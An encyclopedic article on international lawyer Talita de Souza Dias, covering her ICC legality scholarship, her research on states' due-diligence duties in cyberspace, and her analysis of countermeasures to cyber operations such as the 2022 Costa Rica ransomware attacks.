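# Talita de Souza Dias: an international lawyer's path from criminal law to cyber operations and AI

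## Education, research posts and early work on international criminal law

Talita de Souza Dias (also published as Talita Dias) is an international lawyer who qualified in Brazil and has spent most of her research career in Britain. Her early work concerns fairness to defendants at the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. She turned to cyber operations in about 2020, and later to artificial intelligence. In April 2026 she was a Senior Research Fellow at the University of Exeter.

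### States, individuals and the law that binds them

International law mainly binds states. Its rules come chiefly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from customary international law, the unwritten rules that are binding because states generally follow them and accept them as law. The two overlap, so a state that stays out of a treaty may owe much the same duty under custom. Lawyers then argue over whether the treaty only recorded existing custom or added to it.

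The rules of state responsibility determine when a state has broken international law and what it must then do, which is normally to stop and to repair the harm. A state is responsible only for conduct that the law attributes to it. This includes the acts of soldiers, police officers and ministers, even when they exceed their orders. The acts of private people ordinarily count only if the state instructs, directs or controls them. If a government merely tolerates an armed gang on its territory, the gang's acts are not attributed to the state, though the state may have broken a separate duty to restrain the gang.

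International criminal law, by contrast, punishes individuals, though a single raid on a village can raise questions about both a state's responsibility and an individual's guilt. A United Nations inquiry into the conflict in Darfur, in western Sudan, described the Janjaweed militia as acting "under the authority, with the support, complicity or tolerance" of the Sudanese authorities. The same words appear in the International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abd-Al-Rahman* (2021). Sudan's responsibility for a given attack depends a good deal on which of those words fits, while a militia commander's guilt depends on what he did and knew, and on whether the law made it a crime when he acted.

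### From Recife to Exeter

Dias took her first degree in law at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Recife, with a year in France at Sciences Po Lille and the university in Grenoble, according to her biography at ELAC, the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict. She then clerked in criminal law for a High Court judge in Pernambuco and interned for a federal prosecutor, according to the ICC Forum's *Profile of Invited Expert “de Souza Dias”*. Neither profile gives dates for her years in Brazil. In 2015 she received Oxford's Magister Juris (MJur), a master's degree for lawyers trained in civil law systems, with distinction and the prize for the best overall performance. She wrote her dissertation on the discretion of the ICC's Prosecutor, and in 2015/16 she worked at the Court for Judge Olga Herrera Carbuccia. The Planethood Foundation helped fund both that placement and her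 doctorate (DPhil) at Balliol College, which she completed in 2019 under Dapo Akande, an Oxford international lawyer who became a frequent co-author.

Her later posts are harder to date because profile pages seldom give start dates and several are out of date. ELAC's page still lists Chatham House as her current employer. She was first a postdoctoral fellow at ELAC, which is housed in Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. She held that post by 2020, since the school's profile of her lists as forthcoming an article published that year. According to EU Cyber Direct, she led ELAC's project on cyber due diligence. By 2022, when her book came out, she was the Shaw Foundation Junior Research Fellow in Law at Jesus College, Oxford, while keeping a research fellowship at ELAC.

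Dias probably moved to Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, between November 2022 and February 2024. The University of Oxford still gave Oxford as her affiliation for the launch of the book on 2 November 2022. By 14 February 2024, she appears in the video *Applying the plea of necessity to cyber operations* (Dias, 2024) as a senior research fellow in Chatham House's International Law Programme. Her ELAC fellowship seems to have overlapped with the new job.

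She next worked at Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings companies, researchers and civil society groups together on AI policy. She was its International Policy and Government Lead at some point between February 2024 and April 2026. An undated profile at RUSI, a London defence institute, also lists her in the same period as a Senior Fellow at NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia. It gives no start or end date for the fellowship, and her biography in Exeter Law School's *Human Rights Risks of Autonomous AI Agents*, dated 7 April 2026, omits it. That biography is the earliest dated evidence of her post at Exeter, where she directs a project on cyber law in Africa. Her Oxford, Chatham House, RUSI and Exeter biographies list no post at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) in London, and BIICL's staff list did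 not include her as of August 2026.

### When a court changes the name of the crime

The subject of her doctorate came out of a tutorial with Akande during her master's year. The thesis starts from the principle of legality, the rule that nobody may be convicted of an act that was not a crime when it was done. Within one country the rule is fairly easy to apply, because one legislature writes the criminal code and one system of courts interprets it. International criminal law has many lawmakers and courts, and a court is often set up after the events with its own definitions of crimes. In *Retroactive Recharacterisation of Crimes and the Principles of Legality and Fair Labelling*, de Souza Dias (2019) uses the term "retroactive recharacterisation" for cases where a court, in charging, convicting or sentencing, replaces the rules of criminal law that applied at the time of the conduct with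 new ones.

Courts have done this since Nuremberg. The tribunal there convicted people of crimes against humanity, a category new to such trials, and satisfied itself that the acts had in any case violated ordinary domestic criminal law. Most judges and scholars have accepted this kind of reasoning. They consider it enough that some applicable source of law, whether treaty, custom or a national code, already made comparable conduct criminal, regardless of what the crime was called or who made the law.

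She replies that comparable crimes often differ in law, and that the difference can decide a case. Sometimes it favours the accused. The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, counts acts as crimes against humanity only if they further the policy of a state or organisation. Courts have not found that requirement in customary international law, so a judge who applies the Statute instead of custom can convict fewer people. The problem arises when the new rule is wider because it drops an element of the offence, adds acts to the definition, removes a defence, or introduces a crime or form of participation that the old law did not have.

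Her main example from an actual trial is Duško Tadić, whom the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted over the killing of five men from the village of Jaskići in 1992. The appeal judges found that he had shared a plan to drive non-Serbs out of the Prijedor region and had accepted the risk that people would be killed in the process. That was enough under a form of the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise that the tribunal first identified in customary international law in that case. Yugoslav law in 1992 required intent, and it held members of a criminal group responsible only for acts within the common plan. In sentencing, the judges considered the Yugoslav maximum for "similar offences", but on her reading they missed the more serious problem that Yugoslav law had a different rule for participating in those offences. Tadić may therefore have gone to prison for killings for which no law then in force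 made him responsible.

A change of law can also alter the penalty, rules such as amnesties and time limits, or only the label of the offence. The principle of fair labelling holds that an offence's name should accurately describe the wrong committed. De Souza Dias illustrates both penalty and labelling with the case of Vasiliy Kononov, a Soviet partisan whom Latvian courts convicted of war crimes over the summary execution in 1944 of unarmed villagers suspected of collaborating with the Nazis. She argues that the status of such villagers under the laws of war was unsettled until the Geneva Conventions of 1949 at the earliest, so the killings were at most murder or another ordinary crime. A war crimes conviction exposed him to a higher maximum penalty and carries a worse label. The example is contested because the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction in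 2010. She relies on the dissenters in that decision and on the court's earlier judgment of 2008.

She argues in the thesis that recharacterisation is lawful in itself but may become unlawful when it substantively affects the accused's fundamental rights, such as by attaching a more stigmatising label. As a remedy, she proposes that courts apply the criminal law that bound the accused at the time "as such", instead of consulting it for reassurance and then convicting under other law.

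The argument about labels is the less secure of the two. Legality rests on treaties, custom and general principles, and the human rights texts that protect it refer to offences and penalties but not to labels. She therefore has to derive a legal principle of fair labelling from related ones, such as personal culpability and proportionate punishment, and from state practice. A judge could accept everything she writes about Tadić and still regard the label as a matter of good drafting rather than a right of the accused. Dias (2022) kept the two principles together in *Beyond Imperfect Justice*, the book that came out of the thesis. According to the University of Oxford's summary, the book's finding extends to all rules that substantively affect the human rights of the accused, from crimes and penalties to labels.

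Dias wrote several articles alongside her thesis. An early one, in 2017, was on a separate subject, the clause that lets the ICC's Prosecutor decline to proceed in the "interests of justice". She and Akande later argued for using this clause to defer cases in favour of peace negotiations. Her articles from 2018 and 2019 dealt with the nature of the Rome Statute, the crime of aggression and the retroactive use of the Statute after a Security Council referral, the last of which reached the Court.

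### A commander from outside the Statute

Sudan signed the Rome Statute in September 2000 but did not ratify it, so the treaty, which entered into force on 1 July 2002, never bound Sudan as a party. In March 2005 the UN Security Council referred the situation in Darfur to the ICC's Prosecutor, covering events since July 2002. The referral gave the Court jurisdiction over, for example, a militia commander whose men had attacked villages there in 2003, when the Court had no jurisdiction over him. This raises the question of whether the Statute was already criminal law for him at the time of the attacks.

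De Souza Dias lists Darfur among the situations in which the ICC has applied its Statute automatically, although the Statute was not an applicable source of law when the events took place. In her view, the law that applied there was customary international law, Sudanese law and whatever treaties Sudan had joined. In many cases this makes no practical difference, because murder and rape were crimes under any applicable law. As an example of a case where it does, she imagines a commander from a non-party state whose subordinates deliberately attack cultural buildings in a civil war. He carelessly fails to ask what they are planning. Under the Statute, a military commander is liable if he "should have known". Customary law requires that he had information which put him on notice, and the domestic law in her example does not punish negligent crimes against property at all. The ICC would therefore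 convict him for conduct that was not a crime when it occurred.

The real case concerned Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, also known as Ali Kushayb, a Janjaweed leader who surrendered to the Court in June 2020. His lawyers argued that the charges breached the principle of legality because Sudan was not a party to the Statute. The Pre-Trial Chamber quickly rejected the challenge in May 2021. It held that the provisions were in force at the time of the events and that it did not need to ask whether Sudanese law or custom had also made the conduct criminal.

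The Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Court held on 1 November 2021 that this was an error of law. Because Sudan was not a party, the crimes in the Statute "were not directly applicable" to Abd-Al-Rahman at the time. If he had been a national of a member state, or had acted on the territory of one, he would have had sufficient warning from the Statute itself. For everyone else, the judges must also examine the criminal laws that did apply and be satisfied that a reasonable person could have expected to face such charges. This duty comes from article 21(3), which requires the Court to apply its law consistently with internationally recognised human rights. The judges cite Dias's 2018 article in a footnote to the sentence that rejects reliance on the Statute's text alone.

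The footnote is limited evidence of her influence on the judges. They drew on human rights case law and other scholars for the test, and nothing indicates that they took it from her. But they reached the same answer as she did on whether the Statute was already law for the commander.

The Appeals Chamber disagreed with Dias about the role of the earlier law. It used that law to test foreseeability, and once the test was met, the Statute remained the law of the trial. Abd-Al-Rahman's case met the test without much difficulty. He had spent much of his career in the army and commanded other men, and in March 2002 the Sudanese government and a southern rebel movement had formally undertaken to observe the Geneva Conventions' protection of civilians. The judges added that the Statute's crimes generally reflected customary law as it stood when the Statute was drafted. A second footnote at this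 point cites Dias, this time among writers who hold that parts of the Statute go further than custom.

That qualification matters for her example of the careless commander. A well-trained officer can foresee prosecution for war crimes in general and still have no warning that negligence is enough for a conviction. If judges ask only whether prosecution was foreseeable in general, they will accept the wider rule that includes negligence. It is hard to tell whether the Appeals Chamber would have accepted it, because the Chamber acknowledged that legality can be settled definitively only charge by charge, and the defence had not challenged any charge individually.

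Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, who agreed with the result, thought the whole inquiry unnecessary. She reasoned that the Statute had been public since 1998 and that Sudan had taken part in the conference that adopted it and had signed it, so Sudan and the accused knew the law. Her argument has some force, because custom is unwritten and often vague, and a commander who wanted to learn his duties in 2003 would have learned more from the Statute. But a law can be easy to read without binding the reader, just as a Brazilian in Recife can read the French penal code without being subject to it. Dias's approach also has a drawback, because judges would have to establish the content of custom and of Sudanese law for each element of each crime, and then convict under rules less precise than the Statute's.

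Trial Chamber I convicted Abd-Al-Rahman in October 2025. Because the defence had raised legality again, the judges examined Sudanese law, including the Criminal Act of 1991 and the armed forces legislation of 1986, and found that it already prohibited murder, torture, rape, persecution and pillage. Raphael Oidtmann, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Echoes of Darfur* (2025), objected that this relies on an abstract "reasonable commander" who knows statutes and the laws of war, which he considered remote from Darfur in 2003. He still thought the approach pragmatic because it avoided any suggestion of retroactivity.

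Dias's theory suggests a different doubt. If Sudanese law had treated a killing only as murder, the killer would have had notice that he could be punished, but that law alone could not support the label "crime against humanity", which would need a basis in customary international law. That basis is not hard to find for the core crimes in this case, and applying the earlier law "as such" would probably have led to conviction on most of the same facts. Her argument has more force for a defendant charged with crimes in the Statute that are less settled in custom than for Abd-Al-Rahman.

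The conviction covered 27 counts, and the Chamber imposed a joint sentence of 20 years on 9 December 2025 (Sinico, 2025). The defence had already given notice of appeal, and the appeal against conviction was still under way in January 2026 (International Criminal Court, 2026). By 8 September 2026 the trial judges had moved on to reparations. The victims' lawyer told them at the hearing that seven of the participating victims had died while waiting (allAfrica, 2026).

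## States' duty to prevent cyber harm: the Oxford research

### From propaganda to the pandemic

Dias first wrote about online harm as a criminal lawyer. In early 2018 the press reported that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook data to influence the 2016 US election and had worked on campaigns in Kenya, where violence after an earlier election had led to prosecutions at the ICC. That April, in *Propaganda and Accountability for International Crimes in the Age of Social Media* (de Souza Dias 2018), she asked whether the people behind such campaigns could be criminally liable for crimes that followed. She thought they could be liable as accomplices if they contributed substantially to the crimes with the necessary knowledge or intent. People in control of a platform might also be liable as superiors if they knew or should have known of their subordinates' crimes and failed to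 prevent or punish them. She did not discuss the duties of states.

Two years later, on 24 and 25 March 2020, she and Antonio Coco, a law lecturer at the University of Essex, published a three-part blog post on states' duties to prevent and halt the coronavirus outbreak, according to ELAC's list of her publications. An article on the same subject, *Prevent, Respond, Cooperate* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2020), followed within weeks. It found duties of reasonable care in the law on cross-border harm, disasters, global health, human rights and armed conflict. Under these duties, a state must do what its resources and the available science reasonably allow, so a poor country may do less than a rich one, but every state must have some basic machinery for responding. The duties do not require a state to succeed in stopping an epidemic.

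By July 2020, Coco and de Souza Dias had extended the argument to cyber operations. *Cyber Due Diligence in Public Health Crises* discusses attempts to steal vaccine trial results, as well as a ransomware attack that forced Czech hospitals to delay operations. It reuses much of the legal framework from the pandemic article. Judging by the order and overlap of the publications, the pandemic probably led de Souza Dias from criminal law to cyber operations. There is also an earlier link to her thesis, because the careless commander discussed there and a government that overlooks hackers on its territory are both at fault for failing to act. She objected to the "should have known" test for the commander, but she accepts a similar test for states as existing law.

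### Due diligence as a standard of care

Cyber attackers can hide their identities and route their traffic through several countries, so a victim state often cannot prove that another government was behind an attack. Under due diligence, the victim can instead ask what the state the attack came from did to prevent or stop it, whoever the attackers were.

In *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, an article funded by the Japanese government, Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) argue that due diligence is a standard for how hard a state must try to meet some other obligation. They think lawyers were asking the wrong question when they debated whether a rule of "cyber due diligence" exists. They compare the standard to negligence in domestic law, where a careless person is liable only for breaching a duty of care. Arbitrators applied it in the nineteenth century to disputes over the treatment of foreigners, and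 it now applies to duties as different as preventing genocide and preventing marine pollution.

They therefore ask which existing duties of protection cover harm that people cause through computers. They find "a patchwork of different protective obligations" and single out four sets. How much a state must do under any of them depends on its capacity. Each also comes with a stricter duty to set up the minimum laws and institutions that the state needs to act at all. Without that second duty, a government could escape its obligations by never creating a police unit that can find hackers.

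The final report of the ELAC project she led has a similar chapter, according to the contents page in ELAC (2022).

### The four sets of duties

The first duty comes from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which Britain brought after mines in Albanian waters damaged its warships. The International Court of Justice held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". Coco and de Souza Dias argue that the duty arises when a state knows, or should have known, of a serious risk that such an act will start from or pass through its territory. The state must then take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the act, such as monitoring threats or issuing warnings. Sharing information will often be enough. The state breaches the duty only if the harmful act takes place. It must have institutions through which it could learn of hackers, but it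 does not have to search for them.

The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by experts to the international law on cyber operations, has a narrower version of this duty, which covers only acts with "serious adverse consequences" and only operations that are under way or imminent. Coco and de Souza Dias think the first limit belongs to a different rule, on cross-border harm. They reject the second as unnecessary because a duty that varies with capacity never requires a state to do the impossible, even if it includes prevention. Privacy was another reason for the experts' caution, since a government that monitors its networks for future attacks also monitors the people who use them. The reply that any monitoring must comply with human rights law is correct, but it leaves open how much monitoring that law permits.

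Coco and de Souza Dias also changed their reading of the *Corfu Channel* case. In their pandemic article, they wrote that the *Corfu Channel* duty presupposes an internationally wrongful act, which normally means a breach of international law by a state. In 2021 they argued that an act can be contrary to another state's rights without being wrongful in that sense. The later reading suits cyber operations better because many attackers are private criminals.

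The second duty, the no-harm principle, goes back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, in which the United States complained of fumes from a Canadian smelter. It covers significant cross-border harm, even from lawful activity. "Significant" means more than detectable, but not necessarily serious. A state must act once it knows or should know of the risk, and even a small chance of disaster is enough. This duty may therefore call for closer monitoring than *Corfu Channel* does. The state must also keep up with technical developments and redress the damage. On the authors' reading, the state breaches the rule only if it then fails to compensate the victim.

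This last point is open to doubt. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted articles on cross-border harm in 2001, describes prevention itself as an obligation of due diligence. If a careless state has done nothing unlawful until it refuses to pay, the rule looks more like a compensation scheme than a duty to prevent harm. Coco and de Souza Dias see some advantage in this, because a government can compensate victims without the stigma of having broken the law.

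Human rights law, the third source, requires a state to protect people within its jurisdiction from foreign governments, companies and criminals. The duty arises when a threat is reasonably foreseeable, and here the state must actively look for threats. It needs laws that let police investigate and victims obtain a remedy. It can breach the duty by failing to take reasonable measures, even if the harm never occurs. The difficulty is jurisdiction, which normally means control over territory or people. The UN Human Rights Committee has extended it to control over a person's enjoyment of a right. Coco and de Souza Dias find this approach well suited to the internet but acknowledge that many lawyers oppose applying it to duties to protect.

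The law of armed conflict adds two more duties. All states, including those at peace, must do what they reasonably can to ensure that others respect the Geneva Conventions. This duty arises when violations are known or foreseeable, and a state breaches it only if a violation then occurs. States that are fighting must take feasible precautions to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, for instance by separating military networks from civilian ones or taking essential systems offline. It remains unclear whether an operation that only corrupts data counts as an "attack" under these rules.

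### An attack on hospitals

Suppose a criminal gang in state A locks the computers of several hospitals in state B, forcing surgeons to cancel operations. A week earlier, B had sent A the addresses of the servers the gang was using. A police unit in A could have seized the servers, but nobody answered B's message. There is no armed conflict, and A did not instruct or control the gang, so the law does not attribute the attack to A.

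If Coco and de Souza Dias are right, A has nevertheless breached the *Corfu Channel* duty, because it knew of the risk, could have acted and did nothing, and the attack took place. They regard the cyber campaigns against health organisations during the pandemic as clearly contrary to the rights of the states targeted, whether or not they caused material damage. A would not have breached the duty if its police had promptly seized the servers and the gang had switched to others that nobody knew about. The hospitals would still be offline, but A would have made a reasonable effort.

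If B had sent no warning, the case would depend on what A should have known. Months of public reports about the same servers would probably be enough. Some scholars would also presume that A knew if the attack came from its own government network, and leave A to prove otherwise. Lack of money would reduce what A had to do at the time of the attack, but would not excuse A for having no law against cybercrime.

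Under the no-harm principle, B could ask for compensation because cancelled operations are a significant harm, and A would break the rule by refusing to pay. The patients' human rights claim is weaker because they are outside A's territory. They would have to rely on the view of several human rights bodies that a state's jurisdiction can cover the foreseeable effects abroad of companies and other entities that it controls or that are on its territory. If A breached its obligations, B could also be entitled to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make A comply.

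### Old rules and new technology

All this assumes that rules from cases about mines and smelters also apply to computers. Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schondorf, argued in December 2020 that lawyers cannot automatically presume that a customary rule from the physical world applies in cyberspace. He said they must first check whether the practice behind the rule is closely related to the cyber activity, and whether states accepted the rule as law only for a particular domain.

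In *Drawing the Cyber Baseline* (2022), Akande, Coco and de Souza Dias argue that a general rule covers every technology unless something in the rule or in state practice limits it. States can still exclude digital technology from a rule, but whoever claims that they have done so must prove it. Freedom of navigation is limited to certain waters because states developed it for those waters. The ban on arresting another country's serving head of state has no such limit, so it applies wherever and however the arrest takes place. They also rely on the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, although most of its principles are older than the weapons.

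They also deny that cyberspace is a separate place. Its cables, servers and users are all in the physical world. The word "cyberspace" had no digital meaning in the 1960s, when the architect Carsten Hoff and the artist Susanne Ussing used it for their joint studio. Even if each new field did need its own customary rule, they add, a general rule would create a strong presumption in favour of a specific one, so much less evidence of state practice would be necessary.

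The argument from technological neutrality is convincing for rules such as the ban on the use of force. An attack that would be unlawful with a bomb does not become lawful because the attacker used malware. The argument is less conclusive for the no-harm principle, because lawyers already disagree about how broad the general rule is. Akande and colleagues accept that the duty to conduct environmental impact assessments covers only physical harm to nature. The no-harm principle also developed largely through environmental disputes, and the International Law Commission confined its 2001 articles to physical harm. Coco and de Souza Dias point out that the Commission did this to keep the project manageable, and that the *Trail Smelter* tribunal drew on cases outside environmental law. These are reasonable grounds for reading the principle broadly, but they concern its history, and technological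 neutrality adds little to them. The case for applying the *Corfu Channel* duty to cyber operations is stronger because the Court stated that duty in general terms.

### The Oxford Process

In May 2020 ELAC began a series of workshops and public statements called the Oxford Process on International Law Protections in Cyberspace. Duncan Hollis of Temple University convened it with Dapo Akande and Harold Koh, according to Hollis (2026). The aim was to work out how international law applies to real situations in cyberspace, going beyond the general claim that it applies (ELAC 2022).

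The organisers took one problem at a time. Computer scientists, engineers, cryptographers, government advisers and company representatives helped the lawyers understand the harm cyber operations cause and the defences available, according to the Oxford Process' *About the Process*. The discussions informed statements of the relevant law, which international lawyers could then sign. At the workshop on vaccine research, for example, participants noted that intruders can damage the integrity of a trial, and so delay a vaccine, without destroying anything (ELAC, 2022). ELAC's *The Second Oxford Statement* accordingly treats the research, manufacture and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines as essential medical services and as part of a state's critical infrastructure.

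The other four statements cover healthcare, foreign interference in elections, information operations and ransomware. The one on information operations, ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, gives false claims about masks and vaccines as examples. It also includes attempts to manipulate voters, the subject of Dias's 2018 post.

According to Temple Law, over 100 international lawyers signed each statement. The first had more than 130 signatories, scholars and practitioners acting in a personal capacity. Their support is good evidence of professional opinion, but customary law depends on what states do and accept as law. Microsoft sponsored the vaccine workshop, and Hollis has consulted for the company since 2017. Microsoft has an interest in governments acting against people who attack its customers.

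Dias was then at ELAC, and her 2021 article with Coco cites the first statement. In May 2021 she also took part in a United Nations dialogue on due diligence in cyberspace, with participants from Australia, the EU's diplomatic service, Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky, according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute.

### Governments that doubt the duty

The most serious objection comes from governments. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts recommended, as a voluntary, non-binding norm, that no state should knowingly let others use its territory to break international law by digital means. Britain argued in June 2021 that the norm's non-binding status showed there was "not yet State practice sufficient to establish" a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace. Schondorf, speaking for Israel, similarly acknowledged that states cooperate voluntarily,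 for instance through their computer emergency teams, but saw no widespread practice beyond that and none that reflected a legal obligation. Akande and colleagues, who quote both statements, add that Argentina also rejected the duty and that New Zealand seriously questioned it.

They reply that a recommendation cannot cancel an existing obligation. The same 2015 list includes recommendations to respect human rights online and not to damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law, and those duties plainly did not become optional. A UN working group open to all member states confirmed in 2021 that such norms "do not replace or alter States' obligations or rights under international law".

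This reply answers anyone who thinks the label abolished the duty, but Britain treated the label as evidence that states had never accepted such a duty for cyberspace. Answering Britain requires either the authors' argument that a general rule needs no separate acceptance, or evidence that states have accepted the duty.

As evidence, Coco and de Souza Dias could name fifteen governments by mid-2021 that supported some form of the duty, including France, Finland, Japan and the Netherlands, and they thought these outweighed the four sceptics. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* records that Germany also endorsed the duty that year. But the statements vary in strength: the Netherlands described due diligence as an obligation in its own right, while Australia referred more loosely to "corresponding responsibilities". Akande and colleagues also acknowledge that most states had not yet expressed a view on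 how international law applies in cyberspace. Some may have hesitated for practical reasons, such as the cost of compliance or the risk of facing more countermeasures.

*Back to the Roots*, a later article in the same journal as the 2021 piece, still found no consensus on whether the rule is binding. It warned that a crisis could escalate if the victim of an attack and the country the attack passed through disagreed about their duties. The sceptical statements date from 2020 and 2021, so they do not show what those governments think in 2026. In a dispute with a government that still held the British view, state B would have to prove that the duty exists before it could complain about the unanswered warning.

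## Lawful responses to cyber operations: Chatham House and Exeter

### The attacks on Costa Rica

No world police force enforces international law, so outside the UN Security Council, a state that can prove a breach has to enforce its own rights. In *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a research paper published in May 2024, Dias examined countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful acts that a state may use to make another state stop or repair a breach. A traditional example is withholding a payment due to the other state, and a newer one is disabling the servers behind a cyberattack.

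Her main example is Costa Rica. From April to June 2022, two criminal groups based in Russia used ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, to attack the finance ministry's import and export controls, a government payroll system and the fund that runs the health services. Teachers went unpaid and doctors could not open patients' records. The groups demanded $25 million, and one called for the overthrow of the government. Costa Rica refused to pay. Its president declared a national emergency and asked Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain for technical help.

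Costa Rica could respond in several ways regardless of who was behind the groups. It could repair its systems, prosecute the criminals, or engage in retorsion, which means taking unfriendly but lawful steps against another government, such as breaking off diplomatic relations. In January 2023 Europol and the German, Dutch and American authorities shut down one of the groups, as the Chatham House paper records. A countermeasure breaches an obligation owed to another state, so it is lawful only if that state has already broken international law. The same condition applies to suing a state before an international court or suspending a treaty because the other party has seriously violated it. The criminals' acts would not be attributable to Russia just because the criminals were in Russia.

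Dias describes two ways a state could have been responsible for the attacks, without saying that any state was. If the attacks were attributable to a state, they probably violated the principle of non-intervention, which forbids coercing another state in matters it may decide for itself. If the groups acted alone, a state with influence over them might still have breached the disputed duty of due diligence, and Costa Rica could then respond to that breach.

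### Breach and attribution

The conditions for a countermeasure come mainly from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Governments and scholars have asked whether the speed and secrecy of cyber operations call for looser rules. Dias finds no state practice to support special rules for cyberspace, and thinks the general rules are flexible enough.

A countermeasure must respond to a breach that has actually happened, so a government may not strike first at hackers it expects to attack. A sincere mistake about whether a breach has happened is no defence, although good faith may reduce the consequences. The rule against striking first is awkward when an operation can be over in seconds, and Dias relaxes it slightly. In a denial-of-service attack, many small operations flood a website or database with traffic. If the same state is behind them and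 they are close enough in time and cause, they may count as one continuing breach, and the victim may respond to the next wave before it arrives.

Attribution is harder to establish. International law does not specify what type of evidence a state needs or require the state to publish it. Finland suggested in 2020 that the rules might need adjusting, because a victim may be able to attribute an operation only after it has ended, but countermeasures should normally be taken while it is under way. Dias sympathises with the concern but insists that attribution must come before countermeasures.

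Dias may be rejecting more than Finland proposed. Finland's full statement, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, also requires any state that responds to have "adequate proof of the source of the operation". On that reading, Finland wanted permission to respond late. Dias's account largely allows this already, because a countermeasure may seek reparation for a breach that is over. Costa Rica could not have disabled a foreign government's servers in May 2022 on a guess about who was responsible, but if it had identified a responsible state in 2023, it could still have withheld payments to obtain compensation.

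### Demand and notice

Before acting, the injured state must call on the other state to stop or repair the breach. The United States, Britain, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica itself have all said that urgent cases may be an exception, because a warning lets the attacker move its operation elsewhere. Dias disagrees, and argues in the Chatham House paper that the demand is a settled requirement but an easy one to meet. It needs no special form, a general public condemnation may be enough, and a state can rely on an earlier protest about the same continuing violation. In an emergency, the injured state could act immediately after making the demand.

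Her solution keeps the requirement of a prior demand but defeats part of its purpose, which is to alert a state that may not know it is breaking the law. Such a warning matters most where a government has overlooked criminals on its territory, and a demand that arrives a minute before the servers go down gives that government no chance to act.

The Commission's articles also require the injured state to announce its decision to take countermeasures and to offer negotiations, except in urgent cases. Dias doubts that this requirement fully reflects customary international law. She would waive it even in non-urgent cases if notice would defeat the measure's purpose and the two states could still settle the dispute peacefully. Israel and Norway have taken similar views, and Norway would allow a state to act without notice if a warning might reveal sensitive methods. Secrecy also has a drawback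 for the injured state, because a target government that does not know why its network failed cannot know what it must do to end the pressure.

### Limits on the response

A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, given the seriousness of the breach and the importance of the rights at stake. It does not have to be of the same kind, so Costa Rica could have answered ransomware by freezing assets. Proportionality is hard to judge in cyber operations because malware spreads and the harm from stolen data is difficult to quantify. Dias therefore wants states to take more care in predicting side effects. She also rejects the view, which she attributes to the United States, Ireland and Japan among others, that a response may exceed the original injury if a smaller one would not make the other state comply. That view would allow the harshest responses against the most stubborn offenders,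 and she thinks it would encourage punishment and escalation.

The effects of countermeasures should be reversible "as far as possible". If a state has several effective measures and one is reversible, it must choose that one, but it need not look for the most reversible measure. Temporarily blocking a server is therefore safer than wiping it. In Dias's view, permanent damage is not automatically unlawful, but it does less to restore the earlier situation and can easily become punishment. Countermeasures must end once the other state has complied.

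The articles allow countermeasures only "to induce" a state to comply, but a hack-back, an operation that disables the attacker's own systems, can stop an attack whether or not the government behind it changes its mind. Dias reads the phrase broadly enough to include securing compliance directly. She points out that several states wrote of securing compliance in their comments on the articles, and that pressure on a state is often hard to separate from action against the means it is using. Her argument is plausible. On a narrower reading, Costa Rica could have frozen a state's assets while that state's attack continued, but could not have disabled the servers used in it.

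A countermeasure may not involve force, even at a low level, or violate other rules that allow no exceptions, such as the ban on genocide. The injured state must also respect diplomats and embassies, follow any agreed procedure for settling the dispute, and respect "fundamental human rights", a phrase the Commission did not define. Dias argues that it matters little whether a right is "fundamental", because a countermeasure excuses only breaches of duties owed to the responsible state, and states owe human rights obligations to others as well. If Costa Rica's response involved reading private messages or interrupting a hospital's systems, it would have to justify doing so under human rights law.

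The same reasoning protects third countries. If an injured state breaks into a server in a third country to reach the attacker, and violates that country's rights, the attacker's wrongdoing does not excuse the violation. The African Union (2024), in its common position on international law in cyberspace adopted that January, treats any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems on another's territory as unlawful, however slight the effects. If that is correct, many hack-backs would violate a third country's rights even when they were justified against the attacker.

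### Help from other states

Costa Rica asked for foreign help, as many small states would have to. Repairing its networks with its consent raised no legal difficulty, but it is less clear whether another government could have taken countermeasures against the responsible state on Costa Rica's behalf.

States owe some obligations, such as those not to use force or commit genocide, to the international community as a whole. Dias uses the term "general interest countermeasures" for responses by states that have a legal interest in such an obligation but were not injured. The Commission left their legality open in 2001 because it found few examples. Since then, governments have frozen assets and cut trade or air links in response to abuses in Myanmar, Libya and Syria, to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and to Belarus's diversion of an airliner in 2021.

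This practice is weaker evidence than it appears, because governments usually call the measures sanctions and do not explain their legal basis. A trade ban may break no obligation if the two countries have no trade agreement, and some governments do not consider asset freezes unlawful. A government that thinks it is acting lawfully is not claiming a right to break the law in the general interest. By May 2024, Estonia, Ireland, Poland and Costa Rica had nevertheless supported such countermeasures in their statements on cyberspace, while Canada and France had rejected them. Russia, China, Iran and Brazil also objected to the general idea. Dias concludes that customary international law did not yet recognise the right but was moving towards doing so. Her examples of the obligations concerned do not include non-intervention, so even a change in the law might not have helped Costa Rica's allies.

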